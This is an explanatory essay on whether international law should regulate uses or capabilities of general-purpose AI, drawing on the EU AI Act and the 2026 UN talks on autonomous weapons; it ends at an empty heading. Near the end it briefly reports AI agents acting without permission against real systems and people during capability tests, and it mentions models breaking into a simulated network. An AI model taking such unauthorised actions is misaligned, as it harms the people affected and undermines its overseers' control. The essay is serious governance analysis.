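# Regulating uses versus capabilities of general-purpose AI in international law

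## What an international rule on AI can apply to

International rules on artificial intelligence (AI) can limit what people do with AI systems or what the systems are able to do. A use-based rule forbids or restricts a particular use, such as scoring citizens by their social behaviour, regardless of what else the system can do. A capability-based rule applies because of what a system can do, or a measured proxy for it, regardless of what the owner wants the system for. A rule against training any AI model above a certain size would be capability-based.

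The spread of general-purpose models has made it harder to choose between regulating uses and regulating capabilities, because these models can perform many tasks and go into many products without being designed for any one of them. For a decade, diplomats concerned with AI and international security talked almost only about autonomous weapons, as Boulanin recounts in *Governing the impact of artificial intelligence on international peace and security*. From 2023 they also had to deal with civilian AI, including the most advanced models. Anyone drafting a rule for general-purpose models has to decide whether to base it on uses, capabilities or a mixture of the two. They also have to decide where the rule should apply among the many steps between a model's training and any resulting harm.

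### From training to use

Treaty drafters could borrow a definition from the European Union's 2024 AI Act. As quoted by the European Commission, it covers a model that displays "significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks" and can go into a variety of downstream products. These phrases are imprecise, and in July 2025 the Commission issued guidance that includes a numerical threshold. According to SCL's *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act* (2025), a notice from a British technology-law society, the guidance counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP, the individual calculations a computer performs) and if it can generate language, or images or video from text.

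The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, counts models that predict the structure of biological molecules, such as AlphaFold 3, as general-purpose AI because researchers can adapt them to many tasks. A treaty that copied the Commission's test would probably not cover these models, which matters if the drafters are worried about biological risks.

Developers of a general-purpose model first collect and clean data. In pre-training, they run billions or trillions of examples through a network of simple connected units, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections whenever the model makes a mistake. Those strengths are the model weights. This stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *Safety Report*, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.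 The resulting weights are numbers that fit in a computer file, and anyone who has the file and suitable hardware can run the model.

The next stage is adaptation, which can be much cheaper. A developer or customer can train the finished model further, for example on radiological images or on the outputs of a stronger model. Training on a stronger model's outputs is called distillation, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek reportedly used it to fine-tune one of its models for about $10,000.

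The developer then either hosts the model or releases its weights. With hosted access, the weights stay on the developer's computers and customers send requests over the internet, so the developer can watch for misuse and cut a customer off. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model. The developer cannot recall the weights afterwards, and users can more easily remove the safeguards and work where nobody monitors them.

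Most people use a general-purpose AI model through a product built around it. The *Safety Report* distinguishes GPT-5, a model, from ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat window, filters and web access. One company may train the model, another build the product and a third put it to use, so a rule has to be clear about which of them it binds.

### The points where a rule can apply

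Along this chain a drafter has six places to choose from.

| Point | What the rule governs | Who must comply | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Chips, computing clusters, training data | Suppliers, data-centre operators, developers | A duty to report large computing clusters |
| Development | Whether and how anyone may train a model | Developers | A ban on training above a set number of calculations |
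| Capability | What a finished model can do, or a stand-in for it | The model's provider | A duty to test a model's skill at cyberattacks |
| Transfer | Sale, export or publication of the weights; hosted access | Whoever holds the weights | A licence for sending weights abroad |
| Use | What someone does with a system | The organisation or person using it | A ban on reading employees' emotions |
| Effect | Harm, by whatever means it comes about | Anyone responsible for the harm | Compensation for an injury |

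Rules at more than one of these points can use the same measurement. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risks" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and tampering. These duties don't prohibit anyone from training the model, and the Act doesn't cover research and development before release, according to the European Commission's *Scope and objectives*. A treaty that banned training above 10^25 FLOP would use the same compute threshold as a development limit, which is a capability-based rule that applies before the system exists.

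The Act treats the threshold as a proxy for capability. The Commission may lift the presumption for a model above the threshold that is not among the most advanced, and it may designate a model below it. A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in 2025, set a threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 FLOP. The order also covered inputs by requiring companies to report the existence, scale and location of large computing clusters, as Brookings' *Regulating general-purpose AI* describes.

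The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act treated AI mainly as a product with an intended purpose. This suits a tool for screening job applications, whose maker can state what it is for, but the maker of a general-purpose model cannot do the same. The Council and the Parliament widened the draft in 2022 and 2023 to cover such models. The final Act bans a short list of uses, sets conditions for "high-risk" systems according to their intended purpose, and puts separate duties on the providers of models. Smith, Stanley and colleagues (2024) explain in *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) Models and GPAI Models with Systemic Risk* that the provider of a model must give companies that build on it enough documentation to meet their own obligations.

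### One model in three settings

Suppose a developer trains a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, and three customers adopt it. A hospital's programmers use it to write software, a security tester uses it to look for flaws in a power company's network, and a military targeting team uses it to sort images. A rule on inputs, development or capability applies before the model reaches any customer, so it applies identically to all three cases. A transfer rule could treat the customers differently, but only based on who they are. Any other distinction between them has to come from rules on use or effect.

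At the hospital, the rules that apply depend on the software. If the model writes a program for staff rotas, the finished program may contain no AI, and the AI Act's rules for systems would not apply to it. If the hospital builds the model into software that helps decide on treatment, the result is probably a high-risk system, which has to pass an assessment before anyone puts it into service and again if its purpose changes substantially. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) similarly notes that the same technology can carry different stakes in different uses. General-purpose AI saves clinicians time on paperwork, while members of the public consult the same systems about their symptoms, where an error can do serious damage.

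The power company's network is a harder case, because a tester the company has hired and an intruder would make the same request and get the same answer. A use-based rule, including the ordinary criminal law on computer intrusion, distinguishes them by whether they had permission. A capability-based rule does not make this distinction. The Act's high-risk list covers safety components in the supply of electricity, and a flaw-finding tool is not obviously one of these. But large-scale cyberattacks are among the systemic risks that the Commission names for the most advanced models, so the duty would fall on the model's provider.

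*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that two OpenAI models can already break into a well-defended simulated network without human help. They succeeded in every completed run, with no weakness planted for them to find. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result measures what the models can do, which is the information a capability-based rule requires. It does not show what a customer with hosted access could get the models to do.

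The US military uses the Maven Smart System for intelligence and targeting. Specialised computer-vision models find and label possible targets in satellite and drone video. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a general-purpose language model, until 2026 Anthropic's Claude, then lets analysts ask about those detections in plain language and can look for patterns across thousands of them. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) reports that Claude worked as a sophisticated interface to the other models and did not itself recommend targets, and that Pentagon policy required humans to select them. Olson's *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that US forces used Claude for "target identification", and observes that the same model can help with a marketing email. These accounts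 partly conflict, and whether a rule against "selecting targets with AI" would cover the language model depends on which is right. CSIS had to rely in part on unpublished documents from the contractor, Palantir.

Whether a military exemption covers a general-purpose model can depend on a single word. The Act, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, exempts systems "where and in so far" as someone places them on the market, puts them into service or uses them exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It therefore exempts the targeting team's use of a model but still covers the hospital's use of the same model. In its summary, the Commission instead describes the exempt systems as "exclusively designed" for such purposes. That wording would exempt no general-purpose model, because nobody designs one exclusively for those purposes.

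### How a treaty reaches companies and people

A treaty binds only the states that join it. Governments negotiate a text, each state that wants to take part ratifies it under its own constitution, and the treaty enters into force once enough have done so. Treaties generally do not bind companies and individuals directly. Each state has to pass or apply its own laws to bind them, and its own regulators, police and courts enforce those laws. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires each party to prohibit people on its territory, and its own nationals anywhere, from doing what the treaty forbids the state to do, and to back this prohibition with criminal penalties. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI is looser and lets each party choose between applying the treaty's obligations to private companies and dealing with those companies through other measures.

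Some rules made above the national level bind individuals or companies directly. International criminal law holds individuals responsible for war crimes. An EU regulation such as the AI Act binds companies without any further national statute, because the member states have given the Union a power to legislate that no global body has. The Act also applies to foreign companies that supply the European market, and providers of general-purpose models can be fined up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

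The number of states that have to legislate therefore depends on where the rule applies. Companies in the United States and China develop almost all leading general-purpose models, according to the UN panel. The United States holds about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China holds about 15 per cent. If both countries joined, a rule on training frontier models could cover most of the developers it addresses through legislation in those two countries. More than a billion people use conversational AI every week, and a rule on use applies only to those whose own government has adopted it or who fall under the jurisdiction of another government that has.

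International declarations, guidelines and codes of conduct are non-binding, so a state or company that ignores one may damage its reputation but breaks no law. Most of what regulators have produced on AI is non-binding, as Smuha notes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*. The G7 countries' 2023 code of conduct for developers of advanced AI is a voluntary "non-exhaustive list of actions", and according to the Brookings analysis, it probably cannot change much in industry without some link to enforcement. A binding text may also be weakly enforced, and a voluntary one can gain force later if a statute or contract refers to it. Negotiators sometimes leave open whether a text will be binding. In 2023, the parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the main forum for talks on autonomous weapons, told their experts to work on elements of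 an instrument "without prejudging its nature".

Whether a rule is binding and whether it bans something are separate questions. A ban forbids an activity outright or with stated exceptions, while a restriction allows it on conditions. European law on facial recognition contains both. Police may not use it to identify people in public places in real time, except where national law allows this for purposes such as finding a missing person or investigating one of 16 listed types of serious crime. Police may identify a suspect afterwards from recorded footage, but they need prior authorisation from a judicial or administrative authority. The exceptions to the ban also require authorisation, so the ban and the restriction can look much alike in practice. They differ in how they treat cases nobody foresaw, which are unlawful under the ban but lawful under the restriction if the police meet the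 conditions.

### Law that already applies

Much of international law governs the use of AI without mentioning it. The law of armed conflict requires warring parties to distinguish civilians from combatants, refrain from attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive, and take feasible precautions, including checking that targets are military. These duties apply to a strike whether or not staff used a language model to plan it. Much of this law is also customary, meaning that it binds states through general practice even if they have not joined the relevant treaty. Human rights law applies similarly in peacetime. A government that watches its population or decides who may cross a border must respect privacy and equal treatment, whatever software it uses. EU lawmakers relied on this body of law when they left military AI out of the AI Act. The Act's preamble, as reproduced in Mishcon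 de Reya's *Recital 24*, describes public international law as "the more appropriate legal framework".

The law of armed conflict mostly regulates how technology is used and the effects of that use. During the war that began in February 2026, a US missile killed 175 people at a girls' school in Minab, Iran. Defense One reports that the building had once belonged to a neighbouring military base, and that military intelligence had apparently missed that the two were separated years earlier. The duty to verify the target applied regardless of what part, if any, an AI model played. But the law contains very little about who may train a capable model or pass it on.

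In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic disputed whether existing law should be the only limit on the Pentagon's use of Claude. Anthropic's terms restricted its use for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon wanted to replace those terms with "any lawful use". When Anthropic refused, the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk, and Anthropic challenged the designation in court. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that, according to the Pentagon's research chief, about 90 per cent of its classified work had moved to other companies' models by September. All the Maven work had moved months earlier, and Maven's users were by then working with models from OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic's terms restricted only uses of its own model, and the Pentagon could switch to others.

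## What the autonomous weapons talks show about regulating a software function

International talks on fully autonomous lethal weapons, one of the two uses that Anthropic's terms restricted, began in 2013. Governments did not agree on a description of these weapons until September 2026, and they still have no treaty on them. The talks are the closest precedent for a rule on general-purpose models, because autonomy in a weapon is also a software function. They have taken this long partly because it is hard to define a software function well enough to regulate it, and partly because some of the governments that helped settle the definition did not want a binding rule.

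The talks take place under the 1980 UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 parties. The parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS). The Group works and adopts its reports by consensus (GGE on LAWS, 2022), so a single party can block an outcome. From 2024 the Group worked from a "rolling text", a draft that its Dutch chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept revising.

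### Why autonomy is hard to define

Most arms treaties name an object, such as a mine or a chemical. Conn (2025) contrasts the usual ways of classifying weapons, such as by munition or purpose, with the category of autonomous weapons, which covers any weapon with certain built-in abilities, regardless of what it fires or what it is for. Abilities such as navigating, avoiding obstacles, identifying targets and helping people make decisions are widespread in modern weapons.

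Two drones can have the same airframe, camera and warhead, but one shows its operator each target it finds and waits for approval, while the other attacks immediately. The difference may be a single software setting, which an update can change long after the drone has left the factory. An inspector who examined both drones might be unable to tell them apart, which is one reason compliance is hard to check. The 18 December 2025 draft of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) addressed such changes in two places. States were to review any modification that significantly affected how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets. They were also to ensure that a weapon could not significantly alter its own mission parameters, for example through real-time machine learning, without human intervention.

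Much of the software used in autonomous weapons also has harmless civilian uses. Code that steers a military drone round a building could also steer a delivery robot. When the Group opened its last session on 31 August 2026, India objected that the "technological components" in the draft were not weapons in themselves and had more peaceful applications than military ones, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). India wanted an extra paragraph to protect civilian research.

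Some autonomous weapons are also widely accepted. Many warships carry close-in weapon systems, guns that detect incoming missiles and shoot them down faster than a crew could react. Norway cited these and certain "fire-and-forget" munitions as existing systems that some delegations wanted to exclude from the description. Norway would have been content to include them because it thought they raised no particular concern about human control. But a description that excludes them needs a criterion other than autonomy.

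### How the wording changed

The international lawyer Aurel Sari traces part of the drafting history in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law. In November 2024 the chair's draft described an "integrated combination" of weapons and technological components. By December 2025 this had become a "functionally integrated combination", and in June 2026 the wording changed again to weapons and "functionally integrated technological components".

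Delegations disagreed about the phrase's effect. Israel thought it widened the description to include outside systems that merely supply a weapon with information, and proposed "their integral technological components" instead. The United States said that the phrase "really doesn't work for us" and suggested components "whose integrated functions enable the system" to find and attack a target. Russia wanted to keep the phrase or something like it, so that the description would also cover a weapon whose sensors, command post and launcher are separate units. Sari, unlike Israel, reads functional integration as a limit, because it brought in only components with a meaningful link to the weapon. The chair finally replaced the phrase with "operating together", which he said conveyed the same meaning while avoiding terms that delegations understood differently.

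A second dispute concerned the word "identify". In a working paper, Sari (2026) quotes an older formula for weapons that "select and engage" targets without human intervention. The Group's drafts added identification, which means recognising that an object is of a kind the weapon may attack. Norway recalled that identification had once been an alternative criterion but had then become one of three requirements, so that a system must identify, select and engage a target to qualify. Accepting this was "a big concession" for Norway. France pointed out that if a weapon is autonomous in only one part of the process, the description does not cover it and only existing law applies. The Group had already discussed the issue a year earlier. *Make It or Break It* (Varella, 2025) describes a September 2025 discussion of wording on these functions from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC),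 the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict.

South Africa then proposed "positively identify" to build reliability into the description. Norway sympathised but pointed out that the change would exclude weapons too crude to identify their targets reliably, and that these weapons are more worrying than the rest. The description of what a rule covers should not be limited to systems that already meet the standard the rule is meant to enforce.

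The hardest drafting problem was deciding how much human choice takes a weapon out of the description, because someone always decides in advance what an autonomous weapon may attack. Subparagraph (a) therefore covers a weapon even if a human being has designed, programmed or otherwise determined a set of potential targets, but excludes it if the people planning or carrying out the attack determine the "specific target" or "specific group of targets".

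Pakistan warned that the exclusion could exempt weapons the text was meant to cover. Military planners commonly define groups of targets by their characteristics. If "all tanks in this district" counted as a specific group, the exclusion would cover a munition that searched a wide area for tanks and selected which ones to attack, although weapons like that had prompted the talks. The ICRC and Switzerland raised the same problem. Brazil also described a munition that a commander sends after one particular target but that circles for hours or days while conditions on the ground change. It proposed that the exclusion should apply only if people also determine the time and circumstances of the attack.

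The agreed description opens paragraph 25 of the report the Group adopted on 4 September 2026 (CCW/GGE.1/2026/3). It covers weapons and technological components "operating together" if the combination "is capable of" finding and recognising a target, choosing it and attacking it, with loss of life as a result, while no human operator intervenes.

### Capability instead of purpose

The words "is capable of" settled a disagreement over whether to refer to purpose. Israel, China and India had each asked for some form of "designed to". Israel argued that design reflects a weapon's intended use and that existing CCW protocols already use such language, as the protocol on blinding lasers does. India said that the point was not a red line, and it distinguished "designed to" from "primarily designed to", a phrase in the CCW's protocol on incendiary weapons that had led to disputes.

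Switzerland replied that a design test would shift attention from what a weapon can do to the purpose its maker states. Norway called design intent "a very fickle thing to prove". It said that most weapons are not designed specifically to kill people; they cause some physical effect, and their users decide what to do with it. China had asked for the wording "designed to be used to kill people", which Norway thought would reduce the subject to anti-personnel weapons.

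The argument about lethality overlapped with this one. Russia wanted the description to include "causing death to a person", and the United States, India and Israel wanted "with lethal force". Norway objected that if death itself were the criterion, nobody could classify a weapon until someone had fired it. The adopted text mentions loss of life as something the weapon is capable of causing.

On the last day the chair put his understanding of the paragraph on record. According to the United Nations transcript, he said that "is capable of" applies to everything that follows it, including the manner of engagement. "What matters is what a system is capable of doing," he said, not the purpose for which it was designed or its primary function. The Group had considered proposals based on those criteria and not adopted them. He also addressed Pakistan's problem, explaining that a "specific group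 of targets" is one determined by the people responsible for the attack, such as a particular formation of vehicles. A system that chooses its targets from a category remains covered.

The chair then invited comments. Only Turkey spoke, and it said it would not discuss paragraph 25, though it later called the paragraph descriptive and open to future revision. The chair's statement is not part of paragraph 25, but a government that later argues for a design-purpose test will have to explain why the record should not count.

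Sari objects that the new wording may cover too much. A military weather station can send data to a missile battery, but the battery can fire without it. The earlier drafts would have excluded the station because it was not functionally integrated with the weapon. "Operating together" is looser. In a modern network, a sensor may detect a possible target, an analytical program may check it and a third unit may fire, and these roles can shift between units as circumstances change. Nobody can then say in advance which combination makes up the weapon. Read literally, the word "capable" could cover sensors and software merely because they might feed into an attack. States might then have to put them through the legal review that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the law of armed conflict, requires for new weapons.

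An over-inclusive description does little harm while no duties attach to it, but it would become a problem once a treaty required its parties to test, review or give up everything the description covers. Pakistan told the Group that paragraph 25 does not by itself prohibit or permit anything. Norway preferred a broad description for now because states would find it easier to narrow later than to widen.

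### What the other paragraphs restrict

The description covers what weapons can do, but most of the accompanying rules govern their use. The December 2025 draft is an example.

| Provision in the December 2025 draft | What it restricts |
|---|---|
| No use of LAWS that are inherently indiscriminate, cause unnecessary suffering or cannot otherwise comply with the law of armed conflict | Use of a class of weapon |
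| No use of LAWS whose effects in an attack people cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires | Use, judged by effects |
| No attacks on civilians or civilian objects with LAWS | Use |
| No manufacture, acquisition, stockpiling or transfer of LAWS that cannot be used lawfully, with an exception for training and countermeasures | The weapon itself |
| Human judgement and control, through limits on targets, duration, area and number of engagements | Use |
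| A means of deactivating the weapon in time, or a self-destruct mechanism | Design |
| Legal reviews, testing and training before deployment | Procedure during development and acquisition |

The chair removed the paragraph on manufacture and transfer, the provision closest to a conventional arms ban, and left the matter to future negotiations. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he explained in the sitting of 3 September that some delegations could not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening obligations that states already have. Austria, Belgium and Brazil regretted the deletion, and Armenia would have liked the revised text to address the risk that such weapons pass into the wrong hands.

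Even the deleted paragraph would have applied only to weapons that nobody could use lawfully. This excludes most weapons of concern, because almost any weapon has some lawful use, such as attacking a warship on an empty sea. The remaining rules restrict what commanders do, specify what effects they must be able to foresee, and set some requirements for the weapon's design and testing. The chair later summarised the adopted report as containing prohibitions and regulations based on the law of armed conflict, a requirement of control and human judgement, measures to reduce risk over a weapon's life, and measures on responsibility.

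Many delegations describe this as a two-tier approach, in which states prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the design and use of the others. The ICRC supports the approach but thought the July 2026 draft was too weak in both tiers. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed two additions so that the text would do more than restate existing law.

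The first was a ban on developing or using autonomous weapons against people. It would cover weapons "designed or used" so that they are "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", and any weapon whose target profile otherwise represents people. The ICRC thought such a weapon would risk unlawful attacks in almost any realistic battle, including attacks on wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also expected the weapons to spread to police forces, armed groups and criminals. Sri Lanka and the Holy See asked for a similar ban.

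The other addition would limit the remaining weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, missiles and military radars. A tank is always a military object, but a civilian bus that has carried soldiers may be back in civilian use when the weapon detects it. Earlier versions of the chair's text contained a limit of this kind, and the ICRC wanted it restored.

The ICRC's wording is useful to drafters because it covers weapons "designed or used" to attack people. A target profile is software, so a user could load a profile of a person into a weapon sold for attacking vehicles. A ban limited to weapons "designed" to attack people would not cover that case.

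### From agreed wording to a new mandate

Turkey's conditions for accepting the report show that some governments thought they were agreeing to very little. Turkey said that the elements create no new legal obligations and do not alter existing ones, and that where the text uses "must", each state is bound only by the law that already applies to it. Turkey is not a party to Additional Protocol I. It also did not accept that the text reflects customary law or that "control and human judgment" sets a new standard. It added that nothing in the report should limit research and industry or require anyone to share source code or training data. It repeated its position that the Group's work should not be a step towards a legally binding instrument or the basis for one.

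The chair presented the report to the CCW's parties later in September, at a meeting recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The Group recommended that the parties endorse the elements and decide by consensus how to continue. Austria called for a mandate to negotiate a protocol and warned that another round of discussion would solve nothing. Russia welcomed the report and hoped for a new mandate, but wanted the Group to remain a forum for discussion.

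On 21 November 2026, the parties agreed to start developing international rules and gave experts two years to draft the text, according to *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), from The Science Diplomat. They left open whether the result will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement. The compromise sets a shorter period and allows for a binding text, but it falls short of the treaty negotiations that Austria and the ICRC wanted.

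### Did the definition cause the delay?

The lack of a definition does not seem to have been the main obstacle to a treaty, and it cannot have been the decisive one for Russia or Turkey. Eleven weeks after agreeing on the definition in paragraph 25, governments still could not agree that the outcome would be binding. Russia told the September meeting that its position on regulation "remains unchanged" and that it saw no convincing arguments for new restrictions or prohibitions. Turkey also still opposed a binding instrument.

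This is a weaker test than it seems, because governments accepted the wording on the understanding that it would not commit them to anything. Subparagraph (c) lets them modify the description and exclude types of weapon later. Norway said that it could "more or less live with" the paragraph and called the relation between the two sentences on targets "constructive ambiguity". That ambiguity is tolerable in a report, but in a treaty the legality of a particular munition would depend on how it was resolved, and Sari expects the open questions to return in any negotiation. The 2026 agreement therefore shows that states can agree on words for a software function when the words do not bind them, but it is still unknown whether they could have agreed on the same words in a binding text.

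The consensus rule explains much of the rest. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign for a treaty, counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the Group's text, including 66 of the CCW's 128 parties, just over half. Under majority voting, negotiations might already have started. On 31 August, Brazil spoke for 39 parties that considered the text a sufficient basis for negotiations. They included France, Germany, Italy and Pakistan, so some states with advanced armed forces also supported it. Article 36 (2024), another campaign group, had predicted that the consensus procedure would weaken the draft and make agreement unlikely. It was right about the weakening, since the draft lost its paragraph on manufacture over the strength of one verb, even though nobody was in doubt about what "manufacture" meant.

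Still, the Group adopted the 2026 report under the same rule, so the rule prevents an agreement only when some government wants to block it. Supporters of a treaty can also negotiate one outside the CCW, as governments did with the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines, but the United States, Russia and China have never joined that treaty.

Governments have a military reason to object to rules on autonomous weapons. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that countries are already developing and using weapons that can select and attack targets without human intervention. Russia told the September meeting that it saw "big advantages" in them, including for complying with the law of armed conflict. China said that any rules must strike a balance with national defence.

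Governments often express such interests as arguments about definition. China asked the Group to delete the sentence on potential targets because it might cover ordinary missiles. A government can contest a word to protect a weapon, and other delegations may be unable to tell this from honest doubt about the word's meaning. But some positions did not fit this pattern. Russia, which opposes new restrictions, argued for a description wide enough to cover weapons spread over several units. India preferred the phrase "designed to" but gave way.

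The United States told the Group on 3 September that the draft seemed a robust enough basis for advancing the discussion, and that its remaining concerns were about stating the law accurately. Its later proposal of a non-binding agreement is consistent with accepting the description but objecting to being bound.

The most plausible explanation for thirteen years of talks without binding rules is that a few military powers did not want them, and each could block them under the consensus rule. The difficulty of defining these weapons also slowed the talks. It gave reluctant governments a respectable subject to argue about, but it was a real problem for governments that wanted a treaty too. Pakistan and the ICRC disputed the phrase "group of targets" because they wanted the rules to work. It is unclear from the record how much each cause contributed to the delay.

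### What carries over to general-purpose models

The structure of the 2026 report could be useful for drafting a rule on general-purpose models. It uses capability to determine which systems are covered and then mostly restricts what people do with them. This avoids arguments about a maker's intentions without banning everything that has the capability. The case against a design-purpose test is also stronger for a general-purpose model, because its developer can truthfully say it was not built for any of the uses that worry governments.

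The words "is capable of" would work less well if a drafter simply copied them into a rule on general-purpose AI. In paragraph 25, much of the narrowing comes from the word "weapons". A hospital that uses a frontier model to write software is outside the description because no weapon operates with the model. A rule on models "capable of assisting a cyberattack" has no similar limit, so it would cover the hospital's programming assistant as well as the intruder's. The drafter would have to add a measurable capability threshold or name the settings in which the rule applies.

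The problem Sari raises about networks would also become more common. If the US military let its Maven system select targets without a human decision and connected it to a weapon, the language model inside Maven might become a component of an autonomous weapon without any change to its weights, and its developer might not know. A rule that placed duties on developers according to how customers combine their models would therefore need some way for developers to find out.

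The comparison with weapons is misleading in other respects. The Group could build on the law of armed conflict, which is why it could agree on prohibitions while some members insisted they were accepting nothing new. Civilian uses of AI fall under many different laws, so a treaty on them would have to create more of its own rules. On the other hand, autonomy has no numerical proxy like the compute threshold. Negotiators can argue about where to set such a threshold without first settling what intelligence or autonomy means.

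The key governments also differ. Russia's resistance weighed heavily in the weapons talks because Russia makes and uses weapons, but it has a much smaller part in frontier AI, where an agreement would need the United States and China. China told the September meeting that it supports continued rule-making on emerging technologies within the CCW, by consensus. The United States had offered only a non-binding agreement on autonomous weapons.

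## Deciding whether to regulate uses or capabilities

The structure of the 2026 report on autonomous weapons will not suit every rule on general-purpose models, which can cause harm in more ways than a weapon can. For each harm, a drafter can instead identify who would cause it and the last point at which someone could still stop it, before choosing what the rule applies to.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides the path to a harm into five steps. A developer creates a capability, users get access to it, someone uses it, a first harm occurs, and wider damage follows. If a criminal uses a model to write phishing emails, the first harm is a break-in to a company's computers, and the wider damage might be the sale of stolen weapon designs to another government. Society can intervene before any of these steps.

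A rule has to apply early enough to prevent the harm, but applying it earlier than necessary tends to make it blunter. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) explains that restrictions on capabilities are often blunt because they apply so far from the misuse. A developer deciding what a model should be able to do doesn't know what an attacker will ask it or do with the answer, whereas a court examining an attack can find out. In general, then, drafters should apply a rule at the latest point where it can still prevent the harm.

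### Four harms and the rules that fit them

| Harm | Who causes it | Last point at which someone can stop it | Suitable rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate misuse by private actors | A criminal or terrorist | After the use, if defences hold; before the person has the means, if the damage is irreversible | Use-based; for irreversible damage, also limits on capability, transfer or materials |
| Abuse by a state | A government | When the government decides on the use, or earlier if it depends on foreign suppliers | Use-based, with transfer controls where suppliers have leverage |
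| Accident or malfunction in a permitted use | Nobody on purpose | Testing before service, or shutdown in time | Conditions on the use, and testing duties on the model's provider |
| Loss of control during development | The system, while its developer trains or tests it | Before or during training and testing | A development limit, or duties on the developer |

For private misuse, the choice depends on whether anyone can contain the damage. A phishing email still has to get past the target's staff and software. Companies can train employees to recognise such emails and limit access to sensitive files, and criminal law already forbids the intrusion. A capability-based rule would add little and might do harm, because a phishing email can look much like an ordinary marketing email.

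Chemical and biological weapons are different because punishing a poisoner afterwards would come too late for the victims, so the rule has to apply before the harm occurs. Anderljung and Hazell describe a 2021 experiment with MegaSyn, a drug-discovery program that normally penalised molecules predicted to be toxic. Two researchers reversed that setting and ran the program for a few hours on a 2015 laptop. It produced more than 40,000 candidate toxins, some predicted to be deadlier than the nerve agent VX.

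The rule could apply to something other than the AI model. A poisoner also needs ingredients and a way to synthesise them, and Anderljung and Hazell think that controls on these probably matter more than controls on the software. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, recommend tracing the whole "risk chain" of a harm and asking which barriers existing law relies on. A model that explains laboratory methods makes lack of knowledge less of a barrier, but dangerous materials probably remain hard to obtain. If a model could design a weapon from materials that nobody controls, that second barrier would fail too, and the argument for limiting the model would be much stronger.

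When a government abuses AI, it breaks a rule that it would itself have to enforce at home. A use-based rule still fits this case best, because the facial recognition that helps police persecute a minority can also help them find a missing child, and a rule on capability would restrict both uses. A limit aimed at frontier models would probably also miss the specialised face and voice recognition systems used for surveillance. Other governments can sometimes withhold what the abusive government needs. Anderljung and Hazell cite the US export controls of October 2022 on AI chips for China, which were partly a response to surveillance and human rights abuses. But a government is unlikely to join a treaty whose purpose is to deny it chips.

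Accidents are the main gap in a treaty that only prohibits uses. *International law and advanced AI* (Baker, 2024) identifies three points where binding international controls could apply: particular uses of AI, the development of AI systems, and the industrial inputs to development, above all computing power. Controls on use would do much to prevent deliberate misuse, but they would not prevent a system from malfunctioning, or its operators from losing control of it, in a use that the treaty allows. For example, an AI system in an electricity network might fail even if its operator followed every rule. A treaty could keep AI out of the most dangerous places, such as nuclear command, but Baker considers this only a partial answer.

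Baker's point is stronger against bans than against conditions. The EU's AI Act permits high-risk uses if the system first passes an assessment. An assessment can reveal that a hospital has installed a system badly or trained its staff poorly, but it is less likely to reveal a defect in the underlying model. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) points out that dangerous properties can arise in training and that users generally have little ability to detect them. Every customer's copy of the model may have the same defect, so the provider is in the best position to find and fix it.

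Loss of control during development may involve no user. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute and two frontier developers each reported that AI agents, which carry out tasks by taking actions on computers, had acted without permission against real systems and people during capability tests. The institute recorded 19 such events in ten evaluation runs, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026). A list of prohibited uses would not have applied, because nobody had put the agents to a prohibited use. A duty to test models before release would not have prevented the events, since they happened during testing. A rule against this harm has to govern what developers train and how they contain it. The AI Act does not cover research before release, so a treaty that copied its scope would leave a large gap.

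### The case for regulating uses

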